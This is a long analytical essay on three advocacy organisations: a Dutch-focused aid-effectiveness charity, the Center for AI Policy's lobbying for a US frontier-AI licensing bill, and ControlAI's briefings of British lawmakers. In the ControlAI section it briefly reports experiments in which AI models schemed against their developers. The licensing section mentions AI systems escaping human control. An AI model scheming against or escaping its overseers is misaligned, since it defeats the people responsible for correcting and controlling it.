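Barely a month after receiving their grant, the founders saw that Sweden's new government was likely to cut aid, which would break one party's campaign promise. They spent two weeks trying to get the party's disappointed voters to write in, but hardly anyone did, and the cut went ahead. Bonde judged the effort "too little, too late". The founders then tried various approaches in several countries but got little response from officials.

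Their access improved as they met more people. They presented a workshop on aid effectiveness at the UK Treasury, an opportunity Bonde put down to monumental luck. In Denmark they moderated a public debate between members of parliament (MPs). Before their first meeting with one Dutch MP, they tested messages on 400 voters and broke down the answers by political affiliation. Cash-benchmarking was popular, but giving aid as cash was less so. In their busiest month they had meetings in three countries' parliaments, and their largest event drew almost 300 people.

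The clearest result came a little over a year after the launch. CEAP had sent Dutch parties a set of recommendations, signed by well-known people including the writer Rutger Bregman, for their election programmes. Two parties then wrote that they intended to give a larger share of aid to the Least Developed Countries, the UN's category for the poorest states.

This fell short of a policy win. A party's election programme comes before even a government commitment, and the two parties might have favoured the change anyway. The request was also only loosely connected to the mission, because a government can waste aid in a very poor country as easily as in a slightly richer one. CEAP never secured a parliamentary motion or a ministry pilot of one of its ideas.

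### Why cash-benchmarking is hard to turn into a rule

Cash-benchmarking tests whether an aid programme helps people more than giving them the same money would. *Committing to Cost-Effectiveness*, a note from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington, explains how an aid agency could use it. Researchers first measure what a dollar of cash achieves, for instance in school attendance or child nutrition. Staff planning a new programme then use studies of similar programmes to estimate what theirs would achieve per dollar. If that is less than cash achieves, they should redesign the programme or choose something else.

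USAID began the first such comparison in 2015, in Rwanda. It tested Gikuriro, a nutrition and sanitation programme costing $142 per household, against cash grants from GiveDirectly. The research group Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) randomly assigned 248 villages to receive the programme, cash or neither. According to IPA's *Benchmarking a WASH and Nutrition Program to Cash in Rwanda*, after about a year neither the programme nor the same amount of cash had improved any of the main outcomes, which included diet, child growth and anaemia. Families in the programme saved more, while those given cash paid off debts and bought assets. A grant costing four times as much as the programme did improve diets and reduce child deaths.

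An official could not easily choose a winner from these results without first deciding whether saving more is better than owing less. Bonde later wrongly recalled the trial as a win for cash on every measure, but he was right that the trial didn't end USAID's support for this kind of work. The New Times' *Alleviating malnutrition and WASH challenges through innovative solutions* describes a successor, Gikuriro Kuri Bose, that USAID funded after the earlier projects ended in 2020.

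Bonde concluded that a benchmark needs a policy for programmes that fail it, but in the comments under the post-mortem he explained why he could not work out what that policy should be. Nobody can sensibly compare cash with monitoring an election in Senegal, or with a music festival in Mali that he said Norway had funded. USAID's *Cash Benchmarking* (2022) likewise excludes vaccination campaigns, infrastructure and support for a free press. A rule could cover only the programmes that are easy to compare, but then money might move to the exempt ones. Suppose a ministry spends €100 million on health and €100 million on cultural events, and half of the health spending does slightly worse than cash. If the ministry moves that half to cultural events, it follows the rule but makes its aid less useful.

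Contributions to large international bodies are another problem, because one payment may support a thousand programmes. The ministry could estimate the impact of everything it funds, using cash as the benchmark, but development economists have been asking for that for decades. Such requirements are also easy to ignore. CGD found that the World Bank was supposed to compare costs with benefits or results for all its projects, but did so for only a minority. USAID only encouraged its staff to consider cost-effectiveness.

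Ministers fund some projects for diplomatic or domestic reasons that they would rather not state, and cash-benchmarking makes those projects harder to defend. Bonde thought that it created a problem for ministers without solving any.

The founders heard some of these objections when they launched. A commenter quoted a finding that Britain's former aid department did not use benchmarks, because its programmes worked in such different conditions and comparable data were hard to collect. The founders replied that most of the difficulties looked "very solvable" and that they would advocate something else if they were wrong. Bonde wrote afterwards that he had been afraid of looking stupid, and that he would have understood the problems much sooner if he had asked more basic questions.

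### Bonde's explanations for the failure

CEAP eventually reached senior decision-makers. Many doubted that randomised trials should guide aid spending as much as CEAP recommended. Others agreed but had little freedom to act, and the plans they made with CEAP repeatedly came to nothing because nobody took the next step. Bonde would not settle on one cause.

He thought the mission was too broad, and compared it to founding a charity to improve public health in Africa without a specific idea of how. A founder working on tobacco or road safety can become an expert on one subject, but someone advising a ministry on its whole aid budget has to know about everything from schools to democracy building. LEEP also worked in several countries early on, but it recommended the same 90 ppm limit in each. CEAP's founders had to learn a different aid budget in every country, and they kept changing what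 they asked for. A narrower mission might not have been enough, though, since cash-benchmarking was a fairly specific request and still proved unworkable. The request about the poorest countries, which a party could adopt in one sentence, made more progress.

Bonde considered weak written material the charity's clearest failure of execution. The briefs needed more detail about each government's own programmes and more input from experts, and officials did not trust the charity partly because its work was thin. His account is believable because he was criticising his own work. The weakness also follows from the broad mission, since three employees and five volunteers could not study several countries' aid spending in depth. Better briefs would probably have helped more with civil servants than with MPs, whose main difficulty was that their parties did not care.

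The founders had also fallen for what Bonde calls the 1% fallacy, the belief that a tiny share of a huge market must be easy to win. Governments have committed much of their aid for years ahead, and political priorities such as Ukraine and refugees take another large part. Hundreds or even thousands of NGOs compete for the rest, and those that survive are good at getting grants. Bonde asked why an official should listen to CEAP when a director of the World Food Programme was recommending the opposite, and admitted he had no good answer. LEEP could show officials how much lead was in paint from their own shops. An MP may have learned something new about public opinion from CEAP's survey of Dutch voters, but a ministry couldn't learn from it which programmes to fund.

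Advocacy can still succeed in a crowded field. Bonde pointed to CGD, which works in the same field, as proof that the concept can work, but CGD already has a reputation and its own researchers. Competition is harder for a newcomer to overcome because moving aid to a better programme usually means taking it from someone else. The organisations that stand to lose are often charities too, with far more public sympathy than a tobacco company.

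CEAP found few politicians willing to spend effort on its ideas. Left-wing MPs tended to distrust the language of cost-effectiveness, although left-wing voters favoured sending more aid to the poorest countries. Right-wing MPs were more willing to meet and already believed that much aid was wasted, but their parties had other priorities. One of these MPs told Bonde, "I have to show my party how this will benefit our country." LEEP only needed officials to act on a problem they had not known about, whereas CEAP needed an MP to persuade a reluctant party. A commenter suggested publicising examples of waste to pressure aid organisations, but another replied that governments might respond by cutting the aid budget instead of improving it.

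Budget cuts gave the founders less opportunity than they had hoped to influence which programmes survived. A ministry whose budget has been halved is already struggling to cut spending without breaking agreements or harming diplomatic relations, and Bonde came to see that it was a lot to ask such a ministry to reconsider cost-effectiveness as well.

Finally, Bonde lost his motivation. He found the reports tedious and the field's priorities dispiriting, and he put off writing emails to Dutch civil servants. Wood left after his first child was born, about a year after the charity started. Bonde thought low morale had caused many of the problems with execution, but it was probably also a result of them, since months of fruitless meetings would discourage most people. Low morale cannot explain the failure in Sweden, which came when the founders had just started, or the difficulty of designing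 a benchmark.

### More experience, one country or more time

Kagel, Ambitious Impact's chief executive, says about a quarter of its charities close within two years and thinks the share could be higher. In Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), she distinguishes ideas that don't work from teams that carry them out badly. Bonde could not say which applied to CEAP. His best guess was that another talented pair would meet many of the same obstacles but might find a niche he had missed.

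He thought a founder with seniority in development would improve the odds significantly. Several commenters agreed, but one doubted that credentials would change minds once a founder had a meeting. CEAP's record partly supports that doubt, because two newcomers gained access to the Treasury and three parliaments. Experience would have helped them more in deciding what to say there. Someone who had worked in an aid ministry would probably have known why a benchmark was hard to apply and which parts of the budget could still be changed.

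Another commenter asked whether CEAP should have concentrated on one country. The Netherlands would have been the obvious choice, since CEAP got furthest there. Bonde credited whatever went well to local supporters of effective altruism, who volunteered and introduced the founders to people they knew. CEAP's Dutch political adviser believed that more time and better execution could have put cost-effectiveness into the coalition agreement, the programme that governing parties negotiate after an election. The adviser may have been too hopeful, but the goal was specific and had a deadline, unlike most of CEAP's work.

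Bonde also accepted that five to eight years of sustained effort might have made a difference. The founders had expected their money to cover the core work for 2023, which implies a budget of about $160,000 a year. At that rate, five to eight years would have cost between $800,000 and $1.3 million. That is cheap if it improves a national aid budget, but donors would have had to keep paying without much evidence of progress. Bonde did not want to take their money for a project he no longer believed in.

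Events at USAID partly support the case for patience. Five months after CEAP closed, USAID (2024) published a position paper in which it called cost-effectiveness central to choosing between programmes. In a second paper, it endorsed cash grants as a way to reduce poverty, and GiveDirectly said that more than a decade of its research and programmes had contributed to the change. But the US government dismantled the agency the following year, before the new approach had much time to affect spending.

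### Who Ambitious Impact wants to try again

Ambitious Impact attributes the closure to the founders being outsiders, which is a narrower explanation than Bonde's. But its description of the founders it wants for the renewed attempt in 2026 also covers some of his other explanations. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Effective Foreign Aid Advocacy*, two generalists are unlikely to succeed. At least one founder should have worked at the aid agency they hope to influence, or at an NGO that the agency trusts. They should also know people in ministries and on budget committees. For work with conservatives, one founder should ideally know right-leaning policymakers who could champion the cause.

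A generalist may still be useful. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Promoting best buys in development spending* recommends pairing an insider with someone newer to the field, so that the charity doesn't default to conventional lobbying. Both descriptions leave the founders to work out specific requests, so the mission is still broad and Ambitious Impact is relying on an insider to narrow it.

The new forecast is also more modest. *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program* estimates that one early policy win could avert a DALY for $60 to $314. That is roughly 3 to 14 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, using LEEP's figure of about $836 per DALY for cash. The forecast for CEAP was 50 to 100 times, although the estimates come from different models. The organisation lists at least ten promising countries and names five: Japan, Spain, Italy, South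 Korea and New Zealand. CEAP did not campaign in any of those five. The organisation said it would launch the new charity only if the right people applied.

Ambitious Impact argues that shrinking aid budgets make the work more urgent. CEAP's founders began with much the same argument, so an insider may first need to find out whether ministry officials have any time to listen during cuts.

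## The Center for AI Policy in Washington

The Center for AI Policy wrote its main request as a bill, whereas the Center for Effective Aid Policy kept changing what it asked for. The bill would have required companies to get a licence before releasing the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for about two years, then stopped most of its work in June 2025 because it had run out of money.

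Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center in June 2023. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* names Thomas Larsen as the Center's chief executive and says its first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. The founders wanted the US government to be able to halt AI development in an emergency, which they called a "stop button for AI". They also told policymakers openly that they were worried about human extinction.

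Most of the volunteers left soon after the Center made its first professional hires that winter. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator who had joined to write legislation, became executive director. By January 2025 he had a team of ten, and the three people in charge of congressional relations each had at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. The Center began with generalists, much like an incubated charity, but by the time it closed it had the insiders that the aid charity lacked.

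### A licence to release frontier AI

In early 2025, no federal law required frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to test those models for catastrophic risks. Some voluntarily hired outside evaluators, but the evaluators often had little time and saw only a preliminary version of the model. Green-Lowe thought evaluators could insist on proper access if a company needed their approval before releasing a model.

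The Center published its model bill in April 2024 and a revised version, the Responsible AI Act, a year later. As the Center for AI Policy (2025) described it, the revised bill exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as AI built for narrow uses. Any other developer would have to go through four steps:

1. The developer has independent auditors test the system.
2. The auditors certify that its safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe.
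3. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards.
4. The office issues a permit, and the developer can release the system.

The bill also covered liability for disasters caused by permitted systems. If several companies had contributed, a court could make any one of them pay the full compensation, so a developer couldn't avoid paying by blaming a small partner that had no money. Private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in damage, but the federal government could sue on the public's behalf. Green-Lowe reasoned that a company will always know things about its model that a regulator doesn't, and that the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to act on them.

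Finally, the bill gave the government emergency powers to intervene if an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. Green-Lowe accepted that some disasters would happen too fast for any official to react in time, and others slowly enough for Congress to pass an ordinary law. The powers were for emergencies lasting days or weeks. He thought that without a plan agreed in advance, officials might hesitate too long or overreact, for example by nationalising the whole industry. The bill also required data centres to check who their customers were and large chip wholesalers to report sales, so that the government would know where to intervene.

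The 2024 version had given officials much more to decide. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), it included criminal as well as civil penalties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through that version clause by clause in *RTFB*. It sorted AI systems into four levels of concern, and developers of systems in the upper levels needed separate permits for hardware, training, possessing the finished model and releasing it. Officials would score each application, partly on the applicant's reputation. Mowshowitz worried that a company could spend heavily on a system without knowing whether it would be allowed to release it, and that officials might favour established companies. He didn't see an easy solution, because companies can find ways around fixed rules.

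Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning government censorship before publication. Mowshowitz thought Cato said this sort of thing about every bill. The 2025 version relied more on private auditors, partly to appeal to Republicans, but a federal office still had the final say, so it would probably not have satisfied Duffield.

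Licensing had seemed more realistic when the Center started. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023 and that the federal government later turned against state attempts to regulate frontier AI. By 2025, Green-Lowe thought that any binding rule for American developers was barely within what Congress would discuss. Congressional staffers would listen politely to a proposal for mandatory audits, but when the Center brought up a ban or pause on research into superintelligence, they responded with "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended.

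### Three smaller requests

The Center also had proposals that Congress could pass without creating a licensing system. Center for AI Policy's *Hopes to Build Consensus on Cybersecurity Standards, Emergency Preparedness, and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) set out its plan for a shortened legislative year, and the Center returned to the same subjects in January 2025.

In *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Center for AI Policy asked Congress to protect employees who report that an AI company has broken the law or a public promise about safety, or has built a model that might cause critical harm. Workers in meat safety and aviation already had such protection. On cybersecurity, the Center proposed programmes in which researchers and AI companies would discuss good practice, and a rule that the companies report security incidents to the government. It also asked the government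 to prepare for an AI emergency as it does for natural disasters, and to require basic safety plans from the developers of the most powerful models.

These were modest requests, and the Center drafted a bill for each. But it was also promoting the licensing bill, endorsing about a dozen bills written by others, and submitting fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills. The Center averaged only about six full-time staff, so it seems unlikely that it could have pushed them all equally well.

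### What the Center did and what changed

By its own count, the Center held over 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, most of them in the second. It also held eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers. The topics included education and the workforce, because staffers who already cared about those subjects might come and then hear about AI's other risks. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate what AI could do, and Representative Bill Foster attended for half an hour. Journalists quoted or featured the Center 46 times.

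Green-Lowe estimated that a typical staffer, who covers many issues, has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a single half-hour meeting could use all of that time. But the Center's 406 meetings amounted to less than one for each of the 535 members of Congress, and it met the staffers who mattered most for AI policy about once a quarter. It must therefore have met many other offices rarely or never.

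The Center had far fewer results than activities. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills. The edits would have given a safety office more powers, protected the financial independence of safety officials and moved new responsibilities to agencies that could carry them out. The Center kept the offices' names secret, as Washington etiquette requires, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very few laws of any kind.

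Three of the offices whose bills the Center endorsed quoted it in press releases, and the House science committee linked to several of its endorsements. The Center was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop checks on who buys synthetic DNA. An endorsement takes little effort and may help a bill attract more sponsors, but it is weak evidence that the Center changed anyone's mind.

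None of this amounted to a government commitment, and the licensing bill had not found a powerful sponsor. A former staff member wrote that "we don't really know" whether the work had made a difference, and described the Center as an organisation built for future impact.

Green-Lowe expected Congress to act only after a mass movement had formed or something had gone badly wrong. Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. He thought AI safety advocates had wasted one opportunity in the spring of 2023, when lawmakers were alarmed about AI but nobody could offer them a finished bill. If he was right, the Center could achieve nothing visible for years and still prove very valuable. But until a crisis came, a donor would have trouble telling it apart from a group with no influence.

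### Why the money ran out

Raising money was easy at first. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit someone but only one to raise a year's salary for them. But funding fell by more than half in 2025. In May the Center had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. The average grant in Charity Entrepreneurship's 2025 round would have covered less than six weeks of that spending.

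Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund all turned the Center down. Green-Lowe said none of the funders who refused gave him a specific criticism. They told him that they had better options, that politics no longer looked like a promising way to make AI safer, or that other people had advised them against the Center. He and his former colleague have offered several overlapping explanations.

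The simplest explanation is that the Center had made mistakes. It hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The former staff member at first put more of the blame on funders, but gave the Center's own failings more weight after hearing from people who knew the funders well.

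Several advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, raised large grants, so funders were not refusing everyone. Even a funder that had supported the Center seems to have had reservations about it. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* listed how the fund would divide extra money among its applicants. The Center would have received nothing from an extra $5 million and $90,000 from an extra $10 million, compared with $140,000 and $290,000 for another advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Perhaps the fund's ordinary grant had already met the Center's most urgent needs, but that was before the other funders turned the Center down.

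Green-Lowe defended the size of his team. Two lobbyists had to cover all of Congress, and staffers asked them about technical details and about which members of the public they represented, so the Center also needed policy experts and organisers. It had lost credibility when it tried to manage without some of these people. LEEP could begin with one agency in one country, but the Center needed about $1.6 million a year, and Green-Lowe saw no way to shrink it without giving up on important congressional offices.

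A second explanation is that funders expect too much of advocates. The former staff member thought funders wanted exceptional leaders and staff with long experience of AI safety or Congress, and that very few groups could meet this standard. Newcomers can't easily get that experience, because there are few junior jobs in AI safety advocacy. The Center had experienced lobbyists, so if this explanation is right, the funders' doubts were probably about its leadership or its record.

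Green-Lowe put more emphasis on a third explanation, that funders favour research because many of them used to be researchers. He argued this at length in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts he wrote as the Center was closing. From public websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He then classified the grantmaking staff of five major funders and counted 19 researchers and five political experts, treating people with some political experience as a fraction of an expert.

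The counts are rough. Green-Lowe kept the first list semi-private, decided for himself who counted as an advocate, and was trying to save an advocacy group at the time. The ratio is large enough that a few misclassified people wouldn't reverse it, but it doesn't show why the funders made those choices. They may have hired researchers because they already believed in research.

They also had an argument for it. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* points to a report on the Soviet nuclear arsenal by Ash Carter and others. The report impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that year to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. But the senators heard the findings in person from Carter and his co-authors, at a meeting that a foundation president had arranged, and Carter helped draft the law. The example therefore supports Green-Lowe's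 view that somebody has to take research to Congress, as well as the case for research itself.

The Center's status as a 501(c)(4) made fundraising even harder. The former staff member estimated very roughly that this status ruled out 38% of American giving. Green-Lowe thought about 40% of the Center's work would qualify for ordinary charitable funding. He was setting up a second organisation to receive it, but the tax authorities had not approved the organisation in time.

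Some of the Center's supporters suspected that funders with investments in AI companies were reluctant to pay for lobbying that might slow those companies down. There is no direct evidence of this, and one of the Center's backers, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

### How much AI safety money goes to advocacy

The former staff member also estimated that less than 3% of all AI safety funding pays for direct advocacy. The estimate started from publicly listed grants, less than 2% of which seemed to go to direct advocacy. The true share is probably higher, because some funders don't publish political grants and the lists leave out individual donors. Allowing for this, the former staff member was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%. A person familiar with the funding put it between 1% and 10%, with a best guess of 2.5%.

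Total AI safety funding is uncertain too. The best guess was about $800 million a year, and 2.5% of that is $20 million for advocacy. But the total might be anything from $400 million to $2 billion, and if advocacy's share is between 1% and 10%, it gets between $4 million and $200 million a year.

The percentage would also rise, to perhaps 5% to 15%, if advocacy were defined more broadly than direct lobbying. The total includes technical research on making AI models safer, which is expensive and isn't an alternative to lobbying in the way that policy research is. Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates covers only AI governance, so it is better evidence of how that field divides its effort.

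### Why funders are cautious

Poor advocacy can make a good law less likely, whereas poor research usually just wastes money. A weak group might use up time that a staffer would otherwise have given to a better one. The former staff member doubted that this happens much, since a staffer who becomes interested in AI may well take more meetings on it. Foster, for example, came to other AI safety events after visiting the Center's demonstrations. But if most staffers have only half an hour a year for the subject, as Green-Lowe believed, it matters a lot which group reaches them first, and a bad first impression could be hard to correct.

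Funders also fear that advocates will make AI safety a partisan issue, as happened with climate change in the United States. The Center tried to avoid this by building relationships with both parties and rewriting its bill with Republicans in mind. Its former staff member argued that politicians would fight over AI with or without safety groups, so what mattered was whether careful advocates would make the fight better or worse. That argument is reasonable, but it also gives funders good reason to be selective about which advocates they support.

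The third fear is that Congress will pass a flawed law and then keep it. On average, Congress has fully repealed less than one law in each two-year term. Green-Lowe chose to lobby Congress largely because federal laws tend to last, whereas a president can cancel a predecessor's orders, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI, and Congress can overrule the states. But this durability also makes mistakes more harmful, especially in a field where a sensible threshold for regulation may be out of date within a few years.

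Legislators can limit the damage by giving a law an expiry date. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would regulate only a handful of the best-funded developers and would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. States could still pass stricter rules. Nine years is a long time in AI, though, and an expiry date also gives opponents a chance to end a law without having to repeal it.

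### What has changed since the Center closed

About a year after the Center stopped work, Congress began to consider ideas much like its own. In June 2026 a bipartisan group of House members introduced a draft bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to use licensed independent auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The auditors would check whether companies followed transparency rules, whereas the Center wanted auditors to judge whether a model was safe enough to release. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor said would require independent evaluation and prompt reports of serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December.

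The executive branch moved faster. On 12 June, worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models, the Trump administration used export controls to stop the company from giving foreign nationals access to one of them, Fable 5. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, called this a de facto licensing regime and said it showed that Congress urgently needed to legislate. Green-Lowe had warned of something close to this, that officials would improvise in an emergency because they had no law to follow.

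No public evidence shows that the Center's work led to any of these measures. Independent audits had other supporters, and the Center itself had published a comment on Senator John Hickenlooper's ideas for AI auditing in 2024. But the Center had been preparing for this kind of opportunity, and by the time it came, most of the staff had been laid off. The Center says it kept a small reserve to review important federal bills in confidence and support a network of volunteers. Restarting properly would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

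Funders have meanwhile begun to hire more people who know politics. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after rejecting the Center. In an undated job advertisement, *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, it sought one or two people from a range of political backgrounds to work on policy engagement and advocacy. It expected those who made grants to direct $10 million to $30 million. Longview's job listing, *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, includes experience in federal or state government among the desired backgrounds.

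In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, appointed Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy. Its announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), says that he will oversee its work on US AI policy and is building a team of grantmakers, operators and policy entrepreneurs. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run the US grants, now focuses on international policy. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving supported early on.

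This partly answers Green-Lowe's complaint, but Watney has spent his career in think tanks, and Green-Lowe didn't count policy research as advocacy experience, even in Washington. Watney says AI will require capable institutions, many of which don't exist yet, so founders may find him more receptive to new groups than funders were in 2025. But he describes philanthropy's job as providing "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room", which sounds closer to a think tank's work than to lobbying for a licensing law.

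## ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence, by which it means AI powerful enough to escape human control. Like the Center for AI Policy, it talks openly about human extinction. But the Center took a finished licensing bill to congressional staff, while ControlAI began by asking British lawmakers to sign a three-paragraph statement. About three full-time advisers ran the campaign and had collected 125 signatures by May 2026. Britain still had no law on frontier AI in December 2026.

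Britain is an awkward place to seek a law regulating AI developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most other leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British law could regulate them mainly through what they sell in the country.

### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez, who trained as an economist and has experience in policy consultancy, leads the briefings. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the team had no insider contacts in Parliament when it started in autumn 2024.

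She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. She then wrote to others who had never heard of ControlAI, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept writing to those who didn't answer. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleague she should speak to next. Her earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, suggests why a free 45-minute briefing appealed to lawmakers. MPs usually have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly any office had someone who could research AI.

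Two advisers attended most briefings. They opened by handing the lawmaker a 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and let the lawmaker read the names of its signatories, who included Nobel Prize winners and the heads of the largest AI companies. If the advisers had opened with their own claim that AI might cause human extinction, they would have had to prove it. Some lawmakers suspected the executives of exaggerating to attract investment. The advisers replied that independent scientists had also signed, and that some employees had been willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to speak out.

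They then explained that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, so nobody fully understands how the systems work. They described experiments in which models had schemed against their developers, and asked why AI companies should not have to show that their systems are safe first, as the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft do. They also brought press cuttings and a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

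Finally, they asked the lawmaker to publicly support the campaign statement. The statement repeats the 2023 warning, says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez kept it, partly because she thought a handful of opinions didn't justify changing a central message.

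She seems to have been right about lawmakers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post critical of this approach, accepts that the approach persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians but argues that most people find extinction hard to act on. The post cites a survey in five countries in which public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The survey can't show that talk of extinction caused the fall, and people who read a headline don't get 45 minutes to ask questions, as lawmakers do in a briefing.

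After supporters signed, ControlAI encouraged them to make a public statement of their own, then to act in Parliament. During one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what to do about the problem, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." After that, García Martínez brought up possible next steps earlier in meetings. She also held follow-up sessions to advise on particular initiatives.

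### How many lawmakers signed

The counts below come from García Martínez's two posts, TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), Fortune (2026) and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum assessment by lgonza and a co-author.

| Date | Meetings so far | Supporters | Share who signed after a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed, plus 8 meetings with staff only | Not given | About 1 in 3 |
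| December 2025 | Not given | Over 100 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Over 150, including 126 first briefings of parliamentarians | Over 100 | Not given |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 | 125 | 48.5% |
| July 2026 | Not given | Over 125 | Not given |

About 23 of the first 70 lawmakers briefed, or one in three, signed. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed, although the number briefed had less than doubled. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win because each took a risk by going first. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and people who saw a trusted name on the list found it easier to add their own.

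The conversion rate fits her account. It excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or before the meeting began. If each of the 160 meetings had been with a different lawmaker, about 78 would have signed afterwards, and the other 47 or so would have signed without being persuaded in a briefing. The true number who signed without being persuaded in a briefing is probably higher, since some meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff. ControlAI's British subscribers had also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to these.

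This was fast for three people, at roughly eight working days per signature. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited supporters at or near the fastest rate. Both authors disclose that they belong to a group founded by some ControlAI staff. The comparison also depends on what one counts. Zero Hour, a climate campaign whose issue was far better known to the public at the start, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year. ControlAI recruited about 75 a year counting from García Martínez's first briefings in September 2024, or more than 90 counting from lgonza's later starting date. But only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, though it had a wealthy chairman and the support of much of the press.

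The other signatories were a similar number of members of the House of Lords and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote on bills at Westminster.

ControlAI has since used the method abroad. According to lgonza, one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits the work with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings there.

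### Debates, an amendment and a bill

Members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. In the debate on 8 January, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

In March a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with its help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment could also have put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

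The amendment does not seem to have succeeded. The bill had moved to the House of Lords by October, and in November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in Britain's rules. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, also found that the government had no legal right to access AI models and that companies had no general duty to report AI incidents.

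On 8 September, Sobel introduced a more ambitious proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict work that leads towards it, and punish offenders with large fines or prison. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

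Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined to support the bill but was exploring narrower national security measures. A backbencher's bill seldom becomes law without government support, because ministers control most of Parliament's time. An earlier one, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, had its first reading in the Lords in March 2025, and Parliament's page for it lists no later stage. Sobel presented his bill as a way to make the government confront the threat.

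### What happened to the promised AI law

Labour had promised binding regulation before ControlAI held its first briefing, so ControlAI was asking the government to honour an existing commitment. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a supporter of the campaign complained that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year later. When a peer asked in autumn 2025 what powers ministers were considering over superintelligence, Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that the development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that existing rules already covered AI.

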